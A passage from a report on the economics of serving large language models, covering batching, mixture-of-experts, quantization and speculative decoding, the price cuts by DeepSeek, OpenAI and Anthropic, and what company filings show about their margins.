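The 18-fold ratio overstates the reduction in arithmetic because a dense model wouldn't need 671 billion parameters to match DeepSeek-V3's quality. If a dense model with 150 billion parameters were equally good, DeepSeek-V3 would need about a quarter as much arithmetic.

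The saving in memory reads depends on batch size. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, so one user needs about 3% of them. If the choices are random, a batch of 32 users needs about 64%, and a batch of 247 needs nearly all. The chips then read almost as much as they would for a dense model with 671 billion parameters, but each expert serves only about eight users.

This helps to explain why DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens in Erdil's model, four times as much as Llama 3 70B, even though it does about half the arithmetic per token. Its cost is closer to that of Llama 3.1 405B, though DeepSeek-V3 runs almost twice as fast. A seller would need nearly 10,000 users in one batch to give each expert 300 tokens at a time and so keep the arithmetic units busy. Sellers with heavy traffic therefore have an advantage in serving mixture-of-experts models.

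### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The table gives Erdil's estimates for Llama 3 70B.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Chips | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 13 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 7 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 4 | 122 | $0.23 |

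Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their size fourfold but the cost only threefold, because in this calculation the cache and intermediate results stay at 16 bits and network delays remain. The saving is smaller in long conversations, where most of the data read from memory is the cache. In very large batches, where arithmetic limits speed, smaller weights help only if the chip can also calculate faster at the lower precision.

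Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each step down in precision cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Halving the number of bytes can't explain the whole saving. Some of it may have come from fitting the model on a single chip or server, since Erdil notes that quantization helps most when it makes this possible.

Fewer bits also make the weights less exact. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so rounding errors grow. Accuracy usually falls slightly at 8 bits and more at 4, although developers can reduce the loss by training the model with the rounding in place. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a larger model at 4 bits did better than a smaller one at higher precision.

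Quantization may also distort the price studies. A host can offer a quantized version of an open-weight model under the same name, so researchers who use the cheapest host's price may pair it with a score from the full-precision version. Sellers can repeat the saving from quantization only a few times, because a 4-bit model has few bits left to remove.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting tokens gives the final text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. At the first rejection, the large model replaces that token and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token.

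If the large model accepts each token with probability *a* and the draft has *k* tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass is

*(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)*

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. Erdil's version of the formula leaves out the extra token and gives 2.95. In his tests with Llama models, acceptance rates ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, which would give 2.8 to 4.1 tokens per pass under the full formula.

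In speculative decoding, the large model reads its weights once for those 3.4 tokens but does the arithmetic for five, so each token it keeps needs about 50% more arithmetic. With few users, this adds almost nothing to the cost because the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle. For Llama 3 70B on an H100 with short prompts, speculative decoding lowers the number of users at which arithmetic becomes the limit from about 300 to about 60. Above about 200 users, it makes each token more expensive, even before counting the cost of the small model. In long conversations, it continues to save money at higher numbers of users, because one reading of each user's cache also serves several tokens.

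Erdil's full model suggests that sellers would mostly use the technique to increase speed. For Llama 3 70B, the speed at the best setting rises from 69 to 95 tokens a second, while the cost falls only from $0.52 to $0.51 per million tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the speed doubles and the cost rises from $6.54 to $7.33.

### Why the savings don't multiply

Batching, quantization and speculative decoding all reduce the time that chips spend reading memory for each token. For a single user with a short prompt, 4-bit weights could save up to 4-fold and speculative decoding up to 3.4-fold, while a batch of 303 saves 303-fold. Batching alone lowers the cost from $23.57 to $0.08, where arithmetic becomes the limit. Adding 4-bit weights would let the seller reach $0.08 with 76 users instead of 303, but the cost wouldn't fall further unless the arithmetic also got faster. Multiplying the three savings,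 which gives about 4,100-fold, therefore overstates their combined effect.

Published gains also overlap, so multiplying them can count the same improvement twice. SemiAnalysis compared the GB200 and GB300 using 4-bit weights, so the chips' measured gain may already include a gain from quantization. The best small model in *Intelligence per Watt*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, is a mixture-of-experts model, so the gain reported for small models may already include one from mixture-of-experts.

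Explaining a year's fall in price also requires comparing a saving with what sellers were already doing at the start of that year. Sellers already used batching in 2023, so their prices reflected most of the 303-fold saving from batching before the recent declines began.

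## What price cuts and company accounts show about margins

Engineers can estimate what a model costs to run, but its seller decides how much of any reduction in that cost to pass on to customers. Competition limits how much the seller can keep, and it is strongest among companies that sell access to the same open-weight model.

### How open-weight hosts hold prices down

Companies that host the same open-weight model sell nearly the same product, so a host with a large markup soon loses customers to a cheaper one. Most hosts also have no training costs to recover. Competition therefore pushes their prices towards the cost of serving the model, which may be too low a price for the developer to recover its training costs.

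Prices still vary between hosts. In early 2025, the American hosts Together AI and Fireworks charged $7 and $8 per million output tokens for DeepSeek's R1 model, while DeepSeek itself charged $2.19. Some customers pay extra for speed or for control over their data. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* says that Fireworks serves the Chinese model Kimi K3 from US-only servers and retains no data. Hosts also differ in efficiency, because a large mixture-of-experts model is cheap to serve only with heavy traffic. The most efficient host needs only to undercut the next cheapest host, so it can keep a healthy margin even in a competitive market.

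Open-weight models also limit what sellers of closed models can charge. Suppose an open-weight model costs 10 cents per task and succeeds 80% of the time, a closed model succeeds 90% of the time, and each failure costs the customer $1. The closed model's lower failure rate saves the customer an average of 10 cents per task, so the customer would pay up to 20 cents for it. If open-weight models reach 90% at the same price, that limit falls to 10 cents, whatever the closed model costs to run.

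The limit is tighter when customers can switch models easily. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that programmers can now try a different model by changing one setting in their coding software.

### DeepSeek's price shocks

DeepSeek started a price war in China in May 2024 by offering its V2 model at 1 yuan ($0.14) per million input tokens. Within about two weeks, ByteDance priced its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan, Alibaba cut the price of one model from 20 yuan to 0.5, and Baidu made two small models free. Engineers are very unlikely to have made Alibaba's model 40 times cheaper to run in two weeks, so most of that cut probably came out of Alibaba's margin.

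The second shock came in January 2025 with R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding benchmarks. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 for output, while o1 cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. OpenAI kept o1's price the same, but eleven days after R1's release it launched a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $1.10 and $4.40, 63% less than o1-mini. It had announced o3-mini before R1 came out, so it may have planned a low price anyway. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of a larger model, o3, by 80% and attributed the cut to better serving software.

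Around 1 March 2025, DeepSeek gave outsiders a rare look at its costs by publishing an overview of its serving system with one day's traffic for V3 and R1. That day it used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, which would cost $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour. The table shows what DeepSeek would have earned if it had charged R1's price for every token.

| Type of token | Tokens (billions) | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
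|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| New input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek reported a theoretical profit margin of 545%, which is profit divided by cost. As a share of revenue, the margin is 85%.

DeepSeek acknowledged that its real revenue was much lower. Many of the tokens came from V3, which was priced at about half as much as R1. DeepSeek also gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free. At V3's standard prices, DeepSeek would have earned about $281,000 from the same traffic, a gross margin of 69%. If customers had paid for only a third of those tokens, the margin would have been 7%.

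The cost estimate also leaves out training and staff, and it counts only the machines serving users, because DeepSeek moved spare ones to research at night. Dividing the total estimated cost by output tokens alone gives $0.52 per million. R1's price could therefore be far below o1's and still cover the cost of serving paying customers.

### The 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three related models, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. It cut the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20% and left that of the largest, Sol, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* notes that the cuts came three weeks after launch, whereas sellers often wait months to lower prices.

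OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to greater efficiency and quantifies two gains. Rewriting the code that runs on the chips helped lower serving costs by 20%, a factor of 1.25. Experiments on speculative decoding made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, these gains give a factor of about 1.44, but Luna's price fell by a factor of 5, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the published gains explain less than a quarter of the cut.

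Even 1.44 may be too high for Luna. The second gain applies to output but not input, and OpenAI achieved it by having Sol improve its own draft model. OpenAI gives no separate figure for Luna.

If the remaining factor of 3.5 came entirely from OpenAI cutting its margin, Luna must have been very profitable at launch. A starting margin of 90% would have fallen to 65%, and one of 80% to 30%. With a starting margin below 71%, OpenAI would now be selling Luna at a loss.

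OpenAI also made savings that it did not quantify. It says that better load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly across machines, "dramatically reduced" serving costs. It also tuned its settings for different kinds of work and matched workloads to the most suitable hardware. These savings could be large, but most should have made Terra and Sol cheaper to run as well. Terra's 20% price cut is no larger than the saving from the new chip code alone. Lower costs could explain both price cuts only if Luna's costs fell four times as far as Terra's. That could have happened if OpenAI moved Luna to much cheaper chips, or expected the low price to attract enough traffic to fill its batches. Luna did attract traffic, ranking third by tokens in mid-August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, according to Sacra.

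Competition explains the difference between the three models more easily, because cheap open-weight models are closer substitutes for Luna than for Sol. DeepSeek had been selling V4 Flash since April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. The cut brought Luna's input price down from seven times V4 Flash's to 1.4 times. According to Woolf, OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task shows that Luna at its old price would have compared unfavorably with another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro.

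Luna probably launched with a large margin, and OpenAI probably gave up much of it to compete with cheap rivals. But the new price was probably not far below cost, because OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna in September at half that price for input and less than half for output.

### Other price changes in 2026

Woolf's timeline shows how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic then responded to each other's price cuts. The table gives prices per million tokens for input and cached input.

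| Date | Change | Input | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, cut for three months | $5 → $4 | $0.50 → $0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | $10 → $10 | $1.00 → $0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | $4 → $2 | $0.40 → $0.20 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | $5 → $4 | $0.50 → $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 → $2 | $0.20 → $0.10 |

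Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needs less compute to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. A saving of a fifth would explain the lower input price at a constant margin. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half price on the same day, and both companies were competing for the same programmers. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* cites Rippling, a software firm whose engineers used Anthropic's models for 57% of their coding work in May and OpenAI's for 16%. OpenAI has since overtaken Anthropic at Rippling.

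The price cuts for cached input probably came more from lower margins than from lower costs. OpenAI and Anthropic had charged 10% of the normal input rate, while DeepSeek charged 2% for V4 Flash. DeepSeek's models may store conversations more compactly, but the gap suggests that the old 10% rate was well above cost.

Woolf estimates that Fable 5.1's cheaper cached input cuts the cost of using the model by 70–75%, assuming that cached input makes up 96–99% of a coding agent's bill. This estimate seems too high, because an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one at Fable 5's rates. If 98% of an agent's tokens are cached input, 1% new input and 1% output, the bill falls by 47%.

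Some Chinese sellers raised their prices in 2026. 虎嗅网's *我每月花5000元养AI，Anthropic拿走了80%毛利* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) raised the monthly price of its most popular coding plan from 149 to 538 yuan, its third increase in a year. Moonshot AI priced Kimi K3 at five or six times its earlier level, though the model also costs much more to run.

DeepSeek introduced separate peak and off-peak rates by raising its prices only at busy times. Its machines cost about the same at night as during the day, so using an idle one adds little to its costs. A higher daytime price discourages customers from using capacity when it is scarce.

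### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus for a share offering, and it added third-quarter results a week later. The table combines Sacra's figures from these filings with the quarterly ratios. "Compute" includes research and training as well as serving customers.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute expense | Revenue ÷ compute | Revenue left after compute |
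|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 | 28% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | 52% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | 42% |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the ratio had been only 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025. The last column isn't a gross margin, because it subtracts research computing and leaves out other costs of sales.

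The prospectus also contains an estimate closer to a gross margin. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year went to serving customers. That is under $3 billion against revenue of $16.3 billion, which leaves more than 81% of revenue after paying for that compute.

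This is probably the basis of the 85% figure in Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. An 85% margin would mean that serving customers accounted for 27% of the compute bill, which fits Anthropic's estimate. If this is the basis, the 85% leaves out costs such as payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of them.

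Including those payments, SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's gross margin at −94% in 2024 and about 65% in 2026, with over 80% on its API, which lets customers connect their own software to the models, according to 虎嗅网. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the public filing, estimated 44% for the second quarter. That now looks low, since 52% of revenue was left even after paying for all research computing.

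According to SemiAnalysis' figures, Anthropic spent $1.94 on direct costs for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $0.35 in 2026. Its prices therefore rose 5.5-fold relative to its costs. If the price of a given capability fell over the same period, the cost of providing it must generally have fallen much further. So a shrinking margin can't explain the overall fall in Anthropic's prices since 2024, though it may explain particular cuts.

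Prices can fall even while computing gets more expensive, as happened in the third quarter. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at well above its long-term rates. It still cut prices, and it estimates that the cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million. Adding that money back would raise the ratio of revenue to compute only from 1.72 to 1.78, so the expensive compute did far more than the price cuts to reduce the ratio from 2.08. But the cuts to Fable and Opus came in September, so their full effect would show only in later quarters.

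### What a gross margin leaves out

A gross margin leaves out training, and it also depends on how a company divides shared machines between research and serving. If Anthropic had assigned 50% of its compute in the first half of the year to customers, it would have had about 73% of its revenue left after serving costs, instead of more than 81%.

Outsiders also can't work out the cost of a token from a margin alone. Strauss and O'Reilly criticise Anthropic for not publishing how many tokens it processes or what it earns and spends on each. Without those numbers, they can't tell how much of the improvement in margin came from tokens becoming cheaper to produce and how much from selling more expensive models.

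A company's average margin can rise while its margin at every level of capability falls. In this invented example, a seller offers a basic model and an advanced one, and customers move to the advanced one over a year.

| | Margin, year 1 | Share of revenue, year 1 | Margin, year 2 | Share of revenue, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40% | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| Advanced | 80% | 10% | 70% | 80% |
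| Average | 44% | | 62% | |

Both margins fall by 10 percentage points, but the average margin rises by 18 points because more of the revenue comes from the advanced model. Anthropic's revenue may have shifted similarly after June 2026, when it introduced Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus. Its rising average margin is therefore compatible with Luna-style cuts at lower levels of capability.

### OpenAI and the Chinese sellers

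OpenAI's recent results are less informative about serving costs. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). An operating margin subtracts research and other overheads as well as serving costs, so OpenAI could lose money overall and still profit on each token it sells. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue that October after paying to run models for paying users, up from 52% at the end of 2024.

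Free users lower OpenAI's gross margin without affecting what it earns from paying customers. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that nearly a billion of them each use about $0.70 of computing per month. That adds up to $7.5 billion a year and lowers the gross margin by 20 to 30 percentage points.

OpenAI's margins are also hard to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these deals. Suppose a customer pays $100, the partner keeps $20 and computing costs $30. The profit is $50 either way, but the gross margin is 50% by Anthropic's method and 62.5% by OpenAI's.

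Margin estimates for Chinese sellers vary widely. Zhipu's gross margin on its API was 18.9% in 2025, up from less than 4% a year earlier, and MiniMax's overall margin rose from 12.2% to 25.4%. The Information estimated DeepSeek's margin on its flagship V4 model at 70–80%, according to 虎嗅网, even though DeepSeek's prices are among the lowest in the industry. That estimate is close to the 69–85% margin that DeepSeek's 2025 traffic would have earned if every user had paid. If the estimate is right, rival hosts have not yet forced V4's price down to DeepSeek's serving cost, probably because they can't run the model as cheaply.
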